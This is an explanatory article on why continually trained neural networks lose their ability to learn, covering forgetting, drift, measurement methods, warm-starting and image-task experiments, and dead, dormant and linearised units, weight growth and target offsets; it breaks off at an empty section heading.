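# Long-run instability in systems that never stop learning: loss of plasticity, drift and erratic behaviour

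## What can go wrong when a system never stops learning?

In continual learning, a machine-learning system trains on a stream of data with no planned end, so it keeps changing for as long as people use it. Developers of most current AI systems instead train a model once on a large body of data, fix its internal settings and release it. A system that keeps learning can fail in ways that a fixed one cannot. It may become worse at learning, lose what it had learned, shift its settings with no visible sign, or make sudden large errors after months of working well.

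### Training once and training continually

An artificial neural network is made of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The weights start as small random numbers, and the network learns by changing them.

To change them usefully, a training program needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that expresses how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes this list, working from the last layer to the first. The simplest training rule then moves every weight a little way downhill:

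new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The step size, or learning rate, sets how far each update moves the weights. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent applies the formula above to small random batches of data. Adam, a widely used alternative, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale the step for each weight separately. Optimisers of this kind therefore keep a record of past gradients, separate from the weights.

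*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robot that navigates a house to compare training a system once with letting it keep learning. If the robot's makers train it once and freeze it, they must retrain it from scratch whenever the layout changes, or let it become obsolete. A continually learning robot would adapt from its own new data.

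*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers with substantial new data most often discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which may cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model. Even when a chatbot appears to remember its users, its weights stay the same and its software stores notes in a separate database, as Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) explains.

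### Four failures of continued learning

A robot that stopped learning when it left the factory can still fail when its surroundings change. For example, it may drive into a sofa that its owners have moved. The robot hasn't changed, and it would perform as well as ever if they put the sofa back. The fault is a mismatch between a fixed model and a changed world, and new training fixes it. By contrast, the learning itself causes the four failures below.

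**Loss of plasticity** is a decline, caused by earlier learning, in a system's ability to learn new things. Suppose the robot has adapted to twenty rearrangements of the furniture. After the twenty-first, it gets as much practice as it did after the first but keeps bumping into chairs, while a newly initialised network of the same design would master the room with the same practice. The loss need not be permanent. According to *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), a network may enter a region where training is slow and later leave it.

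**Catastrophic forgetting** is a sharp loss of performance on earlier material, caused by learning later material. After a month upstairs, the robot comes back down and cannot find the kitchen. It uses the same weights on both floors, and the gradient from upstairs data carries no information about how a change affects performance downstairs. This failure and the previous one can occur separately. A robot that forgets the ground floor may still learn the upper floor quickly, and one that avoids most forgetting by patrolling every room daily may still be slow to learn a new extension.

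**Parameter drift** is a slow change in a system's internal settings that doesn't show up in the current error signal and so goes uncorrected. Suppose the robot's motor controller keeps estimates of motor strength and floor drag. While the robot rolls along a hallway at constant speed, only the ratio of the two affects its motion, so doubling both estimates changes no prediction and produces no error. Sensor noise can then push the estimates further from their true values each day while the robot appears to work normally.

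**Bursts and collapse** are sudden failures. One day the robot has to brake and turn on a carpet, where its motion no longer depends only on the ratio between strength and drag. Its estimates are badly wrong, so it lurches into a wall. The large error also provides information that driving in the hallway did not, so the estimates recover and the robot runs smoothly again. Engineers call this a burst. In a collapse, performance falls below that of a simple baseline, such as a robot that picks its direction at random, and the system may not recover.

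Besides drift, the optimiser can cause sudden failure. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then shuffled the labels and kept training. With Adam at its default settings, the network soon broke down, although a fresh one could have learned the task perfectly. Adam computes each step by dividing a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. When the labels changed, the gradients jumped and the first average adjusted faster than the second, which made the steps far too large. Updating the second average faster and increasing the constant added to the denominator together prevented the breakdown.

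### Three ways to measure plasticity

Researchers can easily test for forgetting by giving the system the old material again. Loss of plasticity is harder to test for, because the only way to observe a system's ability to learn is to make it learn something, and the result depends on what it has to learn.

The most direct method is to give the system a long run of equally difficult tasks and record how well it does on each. Dohare and colleagues did this with Continual ImageNet, a sequence of picture-sorting tasks with two classes each. A fall in later scores then can't be explained by harder tasks. But the method works only where the experimenter can guarantee equal difficulty, and the household robot's twenty-first room may be harder than the earlier ones. The Continual ImageNet experiment also had a flaw in its design. The researchers reset the weights into the output units to zero at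 every change of task, as is standard for such problems, which gave the learning system privileged information about when the task had changed. Dohare and colleagues concede that this is not ideal and avoid it in their other experiments.

Where tasks grow harder, a fresh network can serve as the yardstick. In another experiment from the same paper, a network learned to recognise five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to a hundred. Accuracy would fall in any case, since a hundred classes are harder to tell apart than five, so the researchers retrained a network from scratch at each stage and compared the two. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of a field that had no agreed definition, build their proposed definition on the same comparison:

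loss of plasticity = final loss of the continued network − final loss of the fresh network

Both networks train on the same last task with the same optimiser, and a positive result means the earlier training did harm. Many earlier definitions are special cases of this one.

Each comparison takes a lot of compute because it needs a full training run. The difference also shows only the net effect of earlier training, which may leave a network with useful features but a damaged capacity to learn. These two effects can cancel, giving a difference of zero. The result also depends on how long the networks may train. A network that learns slowly but eventually catches up counts as having lost plasticity only if the training budget is too short for it to do so.

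In the remaining method, the probe task, the experimenter periodically copies the network, trains the copy on a held-out task, notes how well it learns and discards it, leaving the main run undisturbed. Lyle and colleagues made artificial probes by multiplying the output of a randomly initialised network by 100,000 and applying a sine function, which yields targets that look like noise. They gave the copy two thousand training steps to fit these targets and defined plasticity as a baseline value minus the average final loss. The baseline cancels out in comparisons between two points in the same training run.

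A probe measures how well a network can learn that probe's targets, and Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that other targets might give different numbers. They defend theirs as the nearest thing to a neutral sample of what a network might later have to learn. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) measures the fraction of the probe's initial loss that training removes, so it needs an initial loss that stays about constant. The older design centres its targets on the network's mean prediction, which makes the initial loss roughly one half (the mean square of a sine wave) plus the variance of the network's predictions, and that variance can grow during training. Bordne and Biedenkapp instead set each target by adding a random sine-wave offset to the corresponding prediction, which leaves only the one half.

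Natural probes have a different problem, which is that their scores can depend on what the model was trained on just before. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation and used Vietnamese as the probe. Models probed just after English consistently did better on Vietnamese than models probed just after Japanese. Such differences often hid the loss of plasticity, which was small, so the researchers had to restrict their closer measurements to a few languages with similar effects. A single probe score is therefore of little use unless it is compared with others in a series taken under similar conditions.

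### Fitting new data and coping with unseen data

None of the three methods defines what counts as having learned. A network may fail to reduce its error on the new training data, which is called a loss of trainability, or it may fit those data perfectly and still do worse than a newly initialized network on unseen examples. Researchers have used "loss of plasticity" for both failures.

The second kind of failure is less intuitive. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) give a clear example in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*. Following an earlier experiment by Ash and Adams, they trained an image classifier on half of a standard dataset, CIFAR-10, and then on all of it. The pretrained network ended with lower accuracy on test images than a fresh network trained only on the full dataset. With the Adam optimiser, five to ten passes through the first half were enough to produce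 a gap, and accuracy fell further when the data arrived in more stages. The losses were small, and the experiment used a single dataset rather than a changing environment, so it provides little evidence of how large the losses may become over a long period of learning.

Methods that help a network fit new training data may not help it generalise to unseen data. In the experiments of *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), most pretrained networks matched newly initialised ones on training accuracy but had lower test accuracy, and methods designed to improve trainability did little to reduce the gap.

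Trainability is the narrower notion, but it comes first because a network that cannot fit new data has nothing to generalise from. Most earlier work measured only trainability, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026). Trainability also suits reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its own actions and there is often no natural division into training and test data. The artificial probes of Lyle and colleagues measure only trainability. Continual ImageNet scores networks on test images, so a decline could come from worse trainability or worse generalisation.

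### The stability–plasticity dilemma and the first network studies

Concern about balancing learning and remembering is older than deep learning. In 1980 Stephen Grossberg, a theorist of brain function, named the stability–plasticity dilemma, the problem of how a brain can learn quickly without forgetting what it already knows just as quickly. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, gives the example of learning a new friend's face without forgetting the faces of one's family. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, say that a recognition system must be plastic towards significant new events and stable towards events that are irrelevant or often repeated, so it needs some way to tell them apart. Stability is not always desirable, however. Grossberg points out that the motor settings that suited an infant's body should not survive into adulthood. Similarly,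 a robot would need to change its motor settings as its wheels wore down.

Evidence that networks could become too stable came from psychologists studying word learning. People recognise and produce words they learned early in life faster than words they learned late. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, trained networks on one set of patterns, then added a second set and continued training on both. The late patterns ended with larger errors, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of training. Forgetting cannot explain this, because it would have hurt the early patterns. Ellis and Lambon Ralph attributed the larger errors to a gradual reduction in plasticity.

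Smith, Cottrell and Anderson, in *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, found a similar result even with all the training patterns present from the start. They trained a small network to reproduce 200 random patterns, and the later it first mastered a pattern, the larger the final error on that pattern (a correlation of 0.749, averaged over ten runs). This is weaker evidence for lost plasticity than it looks, because the patterns learned first tended to be those that most resembled the rest, so some of them may have been easier.

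In one proposed mechanism, early training pushes units to extreme outputs, where they barely respond to correction. Units in these networks used an S-shaped activation function with outputs between 0 and 1, and backpropagation multiplies a unit's error by the slope of that curve. For an output y the slope is y(1 − y), which is 0.25 at the midpoint and about 0.01 at an output of 0.99, so a unit near an extreme changes little even when its error is large. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, report that the advantage of early patterns disappeared when they added 0.1 to the slope and came back when they removed it. Ellis and Lambon Ralph had tried the same change and still found the advantage. Mermillod and colleagues suggest that the number or size of the training sets may explain the conflict, but they leave it unresolved.

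These networks were shallow by later standards, and the studies enlarged a training set, whereas a continual learner would face an endless series of new tasks. The studies also predate the Adam optimiser and the widespread use of the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope does not shrink as the output grows. Dohare and colleagues therefore think the early work offers hints about modern deep networks but no clear answer.

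## Do neural networks lose the ability to learn over thousands of tasks?

The word-learning studies left open whether deep networks with modern activation functions and optimisers lose plasticity. Researchers have since tested such networks, first by enlarging a training set and later with sequences of up to several thousand tasks. In most of these experiments, networks trained with standard methods became worse at learning. The size of the decline depended on the training method and how suddenly the data changed.

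### Warm starting

Suppose a company trains an image classifier and then doubles its collection of labelled images. It can continue training from the existing weights, which is called a warm start, or start again from random weights. A warm start seems the obvious choice because half the data are the same as before. Engineers routinely use warm starts to save a lot of time on convex problems, where the loss has a single valley.

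Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, compared the two options. They split a dataset at random into halves, trained a model on one half until it converged, and then continued training on both halves together. A fresh model trained on all the data from the start. They tried an 18-layer residual network (a deep image classifier in which some connections skip layers), a smaller three-layer network, and logistic regression, a convex model with no hidden layers. With the Adam optimiser, the models classified these percentages of held-out images correctly:

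| Model | Start | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | fresh | 78.0 | 41.4 | 93.6 |
| Residual network | warm | 74.4 | 35.0 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network | fresh | 39.4 | 11.6 | 76.7 |
| Three-layer network | warm | 36.1 | 9.9 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression | fresh | 33.8 | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Logistic regression | warm | 33.3 | 9.9 | 22.2 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers. Warm starting reduced accuracy on new images but not on the training images. Logistic regression was barely affected, which suggests that the problem is related to the many local minima in a deep network's loss. When the images arrived in batches of 1,000 and training continued after each batch, the gap between warm-started and fresh networks widened as the data accumulated.

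Ash and Adams also looked for settings that would close the gap, trying every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in each round of training. Some warm-started networks did match fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights were also barely correlated with the weights they started from, so the second round of training had apparently erased the head start.

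These networks trained without two standard aids: data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips the training images, and a schedule that lowers the learning rate over time. Later work used better training and found a smaller but persistent effect. In the hardest test in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, networks trained first on 10% of the images, half of them randomly labelled, and then on the full dataset with correct labels. Augmentation brought their test accuracy close to that of a fresh network, but a fresh network with augmentation still did better.

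Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, used both aids and trained a residual network on 70 classes of CIFAR-100, then on all 100. Simply continuing was still slower and less accurate than training a new network from scratch. When they also shrank the old weights before continuing and changed the regularisation, the choice of old images and the learning-rate schedule, the network matched the new one's accuracy with up to 2.7 times less computation, not counting the first round of training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate, the size of an update relative to the weights it changes, can restore many of the conditions that help a network learn early in training. The disadvantage of a warm start therefore seems to come from ordinary training settings rather than being an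 unavoidable result of earlier learning.

In the warm-starting experiments, a single dataset grows, and the network never has to switch to an unrelated task. Dohare and colleagues took the results as a hint that networks might do much worse over many changes of task, and tested long sequences of tasks directly.

### Two thousand picture-sorting tasks

In each task of Continual ImageNet, a network learns to distinguish two classes of picture, such as cats and houses. The dataset has 1,000 classes, enough for about half a million pairs. Dohare and colleagues trained the network on 600 images of each class for 250 passes and tested it on 200 others. They then gave it a new pair, keeping everything it had learned except the weights into its two output units. The network had six layers and learned by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.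 The researchers tested each step size in 30 runs with different sequences of tasks.

Some pairs are harder to separate than others, but the researchers drew the pairs at random, so the 2,000th task is on average as hard as the first. Averaging over 30 sequences, and over 50 neighbouring tasks at a time, smooths out random differences in difficulty.

Accuracy still fell. On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. In an earlier version of the paper, Dohare and colleagues report a drop from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about the level of a linear network. A linear network has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values. All its weights are output weights, which are reset for each task, so its performance cannot deteriorate over time. The deep network was still learning each task, since guessing would score 50%, but its hidden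 layers no longer gave it any advantage over a linear network.

The pattern of decline depended on the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the networks did best on the first two tasks and eventually fell below the linear baseline. With smaller steps, accuracy rose at first, as though earlier tasks were helping with later ones, and then fell until it was only slightly above the baseline. Stopping the experiment after a few tasks could therefore have made continued training look beneficial. One of the researchers reproduced the result independently to guard against a programming error.

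Networks trained with L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero, were an exception and kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. The collapse to the linear baseline is therefore a failure of plain backpropagation, not of deep networks in general. Many practical systems already use L2 regularisation, so the problem is probably less severe for them than Continual ImageNet suggests.

### Step size, width and frequency of change

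To find out how general the decline was, Dohare and colleagues used Online Permuted MNIST, a problem that needs less computation. It consists of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. For each task, the researchers rearranged the pixels at random, using the same rearrangement for every image. The results look like noise to a person but contain the same information as the originals. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so every rearrangement is equally hard for a newly initialised network to learn. Tasks made this way are more certain to be equally difficult than tasks made by drawing pairs of classes at random.

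The network saw each image once and received no signal when the task changed. Its score for a task was the percentage of the 60,000 images that it classified correctly as they arrived. This measure penalises slow learning even if the network eventually learns the task, whereas Continual ImageNet measured accuracy only after 250 passes.

Over 800 tasks, a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units first improved and then declined steadily. The researchers varied three things:

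- **Step size.** The decline appeared across a wide range of step sizes.
- **Width.** Networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer trained on 150 tasks. The narrow ones declined most, but even the widest lost some plasticity.
- **Frequency of change.** The rearrangement changed after every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million images, with 48 million images in total each time. Accuracy fell across tasks in all three cases, although the slowest schedule had only 48 tasks and the fastest had 4,800.

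Giving the network more time on each task did not prevent the loss of plasticity. The slower schedule made the changes less frequent, but each one still rearranged all the pixels at once, so this test cannot separate the effect of change in general from the effect of sudden change.

### Adding classes to a growing problem

The third image experiment was closer to ordinary practice. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on five classes of CIFAR-100, then added five more at each stage until it was training on all 100. Each stage made 200 passes through the available data. They used L2 regularisation, data augmentation, a learning-rate schedule that restarted at each stage, and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output using statistics from the current batch of examples. All earlier classes stayed in the training data, which removed the usual cause of forgetting.

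Accuracy would fall anyway as classes were added, so at each stage the researchers compared this network with a fresh one trained on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first, and the incrementally trained network stayed ahead until it had about 40 classes. It then fell further and further behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. Dohare and colleagues consider this drop about as large as the loss from removing a major technique such as batch normalisation. By then the incrementally trained network had made 4,000 passes over its growing dataset, and the fresh one only 200.

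The classifier did no worse on late classes than on early ones, whereas in the word-learning studies the patterns that arrived late ended with larger errors. The damage here seems to have affected the whole classifier.

A loss of 5% is much milder than falling to the level of a linear network, but it occurred even with L2 regularisation and the other usual aids. The early advantage also fits with the success of fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on a large dataset and then adapt it to a smaller one. Fine-tuning involves only a few changes of data, and Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to matter mainly when there are many.

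### Do sudden switches create the effect?

In Continual ImageNet and Online Permuted MNIST, one task ends and an unrelated one begins at the next training step. Much of the world changes more slowly. For example, the English word "sick" has come to mean "cool" over the years, but people still use the old meaning too. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, by Tianhui Liu and Lili Mou, objects that the abrupt switches might produce much of the loss that researchers attribute to continued learning.

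Liu and Mou tested this with MNIST images that carried random labels. A network had to memorise the labels, then a new random set, and so on. With abrupt switches, an unregularised network's training accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. In the gradual version, each label was a set of probabilities over the ten digits, and these moved from the old label to the new one through a uniform distribution that gives every digit 10%. With α rising from 0 to 1, the labels were:

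first half: (1 − 2α) × old label + 2α × uniform

second half: (2α − 1) × new label + (2 − 2α) × uniform

If an image's label changes from 7 to 3, then at α = 0.25 half of the probability is still on 7 and the other half is spread evenly over all ten digits. At α = 0.5 all of the probability is spread evenly, and as α increases further, the probability on 3 grows.

When α rose in steps of 0.02, training accuracy stayed close to perfect, with a minor loss after about task 35. With a single intermediate step, accuracy fell more slowly than with an abrupt switch but was still unsatisfactory. Smaller steps generally preserved more of the network's plasticity.

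Liu and Mou found the same pattern in a small language model that had to learn one cipher after another. This time they made each change gradual by replacing examples of the old cipher with examples of the new one a few at a time. The blended labels could have helped for reasons unrelated to slowness, because halfway through each transition every image has the same uniform label, which trains the network to give up its old answers before it learns new ones. Mixing old and new examples involves no such stage, and it preserved the language model's ability to learn as well as the best established remedy did.

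An experiment in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* varied how gradually random labels changed while keeping the total amount of change equal, so the effect of slower change can't be explained by less change overall. The researchers trained image networks to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 and at intervals re-randomised between 1% and 100% of them. They made smaller changes more often, so that every network went through the same total amount of relabelling over the equivalent of 40 rounds of 100,000 training steps. Networks with 1% changes had some labels re-randomised roughly every 1,000 steps.

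Changing 1% of the labels at a time barely interfered with learning. Changing 10% at a time made learning decline rapidly, and larger fractions made the decline steeper. The trend was similar for three activation functions. How suddenly the labels change therefore has a large effect of its own.

### What gradual change does not rule out

A network can lose its ability to learn even when its inputs change slowly. Dohare and colleagues tested this with a problem called Slowly-Changing Regression, in which each input is a string of ones and zeros. Some digits vary at random from one example to the next, while the others stay fixed for long periods until one flips. The rule linking inputs to target outputs never changes, but the learning network is too small to represent it fully, so it has to keep adjusting its approximation to fit the current inputs. Over 3 million examples, with 100 runs for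 each setting, the error first fell and then rose for all six activation functions and every step size. With ReLU, it rose to the level of a linear model's error.

This is direct evidence that gradual changes can do harm as well as abrupt switches, although it comes from a tiny network. The learner had five hidden units, compared with 100 in the network that generated the targets, so losing one unit would remove a fifth of its hidden layer. Wider networks lost less plasticity in Online Permuted MNIST, so the effect may be weaker in large networks.

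Sudden switches also do not easily explain the milder losses. In the basic warm-starting experiment, the second half of the data came from the same source as the first, and no label changed. At the last stage of the CIFAR-100 experiment, the network had already seen 95 of the 100 classes. But both experiments measured accuracy on test images, so they may reflect a loss of generalisation, whereas the random-label experiments test only whether a network can fit its training data. Dohare and colleagues do not know whether the two kinds of loss have the same cause.

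Networks can also lose trainability while the data stay the same. In another experiment from *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, researchers trained networks on fixed random numerical targets, to which they had added a constant, and then gave them new random targets. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks fitted the new targets, even when these had no constant added. All the networks faced this switch, so it alone cannot explain why some did worse than others.

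Part of the benefit of gradual change may come from the optimiser. Liu and Mou used Adam in all their experiments, and Adam at its default settings can take far too large a step when the gradients suddenly jump. Gradual change avoids such jumps. However, networks also declined in Continual ImageNet and the basic version of Online Permuted MNIST, which used stochastic gradient descent, an optimiser without this fault.

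Liu and Mou also support their argument with a proof. It treats trained weights as lying at the bottom of a bowl in the loss. If a small change in the task shifts and stretches the bowl only slightly, the old weights still lie inside the new bowl, and gradient descent with a small enough step size will take them to its lowest point. The same reasoning then applies to the next small change. Formally, the new loss is

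g(x) = f(Wx)

where x is the list of weights, f is the old loss and W is a matrix close to the identity, which would leave x unchanged. Under this definition the lowest point of the new bowl is exactly as low as that of the old one. The proof therefore assumes that the network can always do the next task as well as the last one with only a small adjustment, which a real sequence of tasks may not allow. The guaranteed radius of the bowl also shrinks a little with each change, so over an endless stream the changes would have to become smaller and smaller for the guarantee to hold.

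Some changes are abrupt, as when a household robot's owners move to a new home. Liu and Mou suggest making such a change more gradual by mixing old and new data, which requires having kept the old data.

The experiments with gradual change were also shorter than those they call into question. Liu and Mou's longest sequence had about 100 tasks, and the relabelling experiment amounted to 40 complete changes of labels. The networks in Continual ImageNet went through 2,000 complete task changes, and at the smaller step sizes they improved before they declined. Gradual change might only delay the decline, and 100 tasks may be too few to show it.

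## What changes inside a network that can no longer learn?

Under plain stochastic gradient descent, which keeps no record of past gradients, a network that has trained on hundreds of tasks differs from a fresh one only in its weights. Dohare and colleagues therefore looked for properties of the initial weights that disappeared as learning declined in Online Permuted MNIST. As training continued, more units stopped responding, the remaining ones became less diverse, and the weights grew. Later studies also linked the decline to units that respond to every input and, in networks that predict numbers, to targets with a large average.

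### Dead and dormant units

A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and an adjustable constant called a bias:

sum = 0.5 × first input − 0.3 × second input + 0.1

Suppose a ReLU unit has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and their weighted sum plus the bias is positive for some inputs and negative for others. A large update then changes the weights to −0.4 and −0.2 and the bias to −0.1. The sum now lies between −0.7 and −0.1 for every input, so the unit outputs only zero. Backpropagation multiplies the unit's error by the slope of the activation function, which is also zero for negative sums. The unit is now dead, meaning that its incoming weights get a gradient of zero and stop changing.

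A dead unit can recover if earlier layers change its inputs. In Online Permuted MNIST, units in the first layer cannot recover this way because their inputs are pixel values, which always lie between 0 and 1. At the start of each task, Dohare and colleagues counted the dead units, meaning those that output zero on all of 2,000 random images. With a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of units were dead after 800 tasks. With Adam, the share rose early and levelled off at around 60%.

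Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a looser criterion that also catches units that are nearly silent:

score = unit's mean absolute output ÷ average of this quantity over its layer

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. If four units have mean outputs of 2.0, 1.5, 0.49 and 0.01, the layer's average is 1, so each unit's score equals its mean output. With a threshold of 0.025, only the last unit is dormant. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and Sokar and colleagues used 0, 0.025 and 0.1 in different experiments.

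The number of dormant units fell in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with fixed labels, but rose when the labels were shuffled during training, with a sharp jump at each shuffle. In game-playing agents, units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect the agents' scores. Dormant units thus have little effect on what a network can already do, but they leave fewer units for learning something new.

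Sokar and colleagues tested whether dormant units impair learning by taking an agent with many of them and training it to imitate a better agent's network. The agent got worse as training went on, while a fresh network kept improving. This result fits the idea that dormancy impairs learning, but the two networks also differed in all their other weights. A dormant unit may also still be able to learn. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that in newer network designs the size of a unit's output is often a poor guide to its capacity to learn.

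### Units that respond to everything

Now suppose the same unit has weights of 0.4 and 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. Its sum lies between 0.1 and 0.7, and ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged, so the unit's output is a straight-line function of its inputs. Gradients still reach its weights, so a count of dead units doesn't include it. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* describes such units as linearised, or "zombie units".

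A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so if every unit were linearised, a network with many layers could compute only what a linear network can. In Continual ImageNet, accuracy fell to the level of a linear network, which was the baseline. Units with smooth activation functions can become linearised too, because a unit whose weighted sum hardly varies uses only a short, almost straight stretch of the activation curve.

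*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) tracks both faults with the firing rate, which is the share of inputs for which a unit's sum is positive. A rate near 0% indicates a dead unit and a rate near 100% a linearised one. In either case, whether the unit is on or off reveals almost nothing about the input. This on–off state carries one bit of information at a firing rate of 50% but only 0.08 bits at 99%.

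In Continual ImageNet, most units' firing rates fell towards zero as accuracy dropped under standard training. The decline was in the later layers, while the first two stayed active. When Robine and colleagues reinitialised dormant units at intervals, few silent units remained, but many units then fired on 75% to 95% of inputs, and accuracy remained lower than with the other remedies. A plausible reason is that units that fire on most inputs make the network more linear, although repeated resets can also reduce accuracy by erasing useful features.

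### Loss of diversity

Units can be active and still be redundant. If two units' outputs always rise and fall in proportion, the next layer learns nothing from the second that it could not get from the first. To measure this, researchers pass a sample of examples through the network and record one layer's outputs in a table, with a row for each example and a column for each unit. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the table into independent patterns and gives the strength of each as a singular value, σ. Dohare and colleagues turn these values into an effective rank:

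p_k = σ_k ÷ (sum of all σ)

effective rank = exp(−sum of p_k × ln p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 94, 2, 2 and 2 give about 1.3, so the layer behaves almost as if it had a single unit.

Another measure is the number of largest singular values that must be added together to exceed 99% of the total. For singular values of 94, 2, 2 and 2, this number is still 4. Dohare and colleagues used this measure for CIFAR-100 and called it the stable rank, while Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) call it the effective rank in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*. Figures reported under the same name in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

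Gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions, which can work well for the current task, but Dohare and colleagues argue that they are poor starting points for the next one. Each task begins from the low-rank solution to the previous one, so the rank keeps falling and the network can represent fewer solutions when a new task arrives.

Keeping the rank high isn't enough to prevent the decline. Lewandowski and colleagues trained a network with a penalty that pushed the rank up, and both the rank and the error rose between the fifth and tenth tasks.

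### Growing weights

Weights tend to grow during training. In a network without normalisation, larger weights make the outputs more sensitive to every change, so a step size that was once safe can become too large. Normalisation creates the opposite problem. Layer normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer's units to mean zero and variance one for each example, so multiplying all the weights that produce those inputs by five leaves the network's outputs unchanged. It does slow learning, though. If L is the loss and w the list of weights, then for any positive number c

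L(cw) = L(w)

Weights that are c times as large must move c times as far to produce the same change in the loss. The slope is therefore c times gentler:

gradient at cw = (gradient at w) ÷ c

A plain gradient step is the step size times the gradient, so it also becomes c times shorter, while the weights it has to change are c times larger. The step relative to the weights, or effective learning rate, thus falls by a factor of c². If the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grows fivefold, the effective learning rate falls 25-fold. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its steps stay about the same length and the effective learning rate falls only fivefold. In the following example, the step size is 0.1 and the Adam-like step has a fixed length of 0.2:

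| | Weight norm 1 | Weight norm 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 2 | 0.4 |
| Length of plain step | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Plain step relative to weights | 20% | 0.8% |
| Adam-like step relative to weights | 20% | 4% |

Under plain gradient descent, the norm of a normalised layer's weights grows unless L2 regularisation or another method counteracts it. Scaling up the weights does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along them and each step is at right angles to the current weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, every such step increases the norm. For example, a step of length 0.2 from a norm of 1 gives a norm of √1.04, or about 1.02.

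Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images and re-randomised the labels 500 times. Weights grew and performance fell both with and without layer normalisation. They then scaled the normalised network's weights back to their initial norm after every task, and it went on learning as well as a fresh network for hundreds of tasks. Because the rescaling left the network's outputs unchanged, this is strong evidence that the falling effective learning rate caused the decline in that network.

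Engineers often lower the learning rate during a single training run, because smaller and smaller steps can be useful. But continual learning has no final stage for which small steps would be appropriate.

Weight growth may also help to explain dead units. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers agents that learn only from data gathered with their current behaviour. Weight size and the number of dead units both correlated with the agents' reward, but the number of dead units did not help predict reward once weight size was taken into account. The study is correlational, so it does not establish which causes which.

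### Targets with a large average

Adding a constant to a network's numerical targets harms its later learning, and *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* traces this to how networks produce the constant. In the experiment, each target was a noise-like value between −1 and 1 plus a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32. The hidden layers developed a pattern that was nearly the same for every image, and the output weights turned this pattern into the constant, even though the network could have produced it by raising a single number, the bias of its output unit.

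That one pattern came to dominate the last hidden layer. In networks without layer normalisation, the layer's largest singular value was on the order of a thousand when targets averaged zero and a hundred million when they averaged 100. This slows training, because a step small enough to be stable along the dominant pattern barely changes how the network uses the other patterns. The harm came from the high average rather than from large targets as such, since scaling up targets while keeping their average at zero did not impair later learning on unscaled targets.

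Reinforcement-learning agents can face this problem as they improve. Many predict the total future reward, counting each later step slightly less than the one before. With a reward of 1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100. An agent that starts out predicting values near zero may therefore end up with targets averaging close to 100, even if its choice of action changes the total by only about 1. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite the offset experiment as evidence that runaway value estimates are a specific cause of severe plasticity loss.

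### The moments after a task switch

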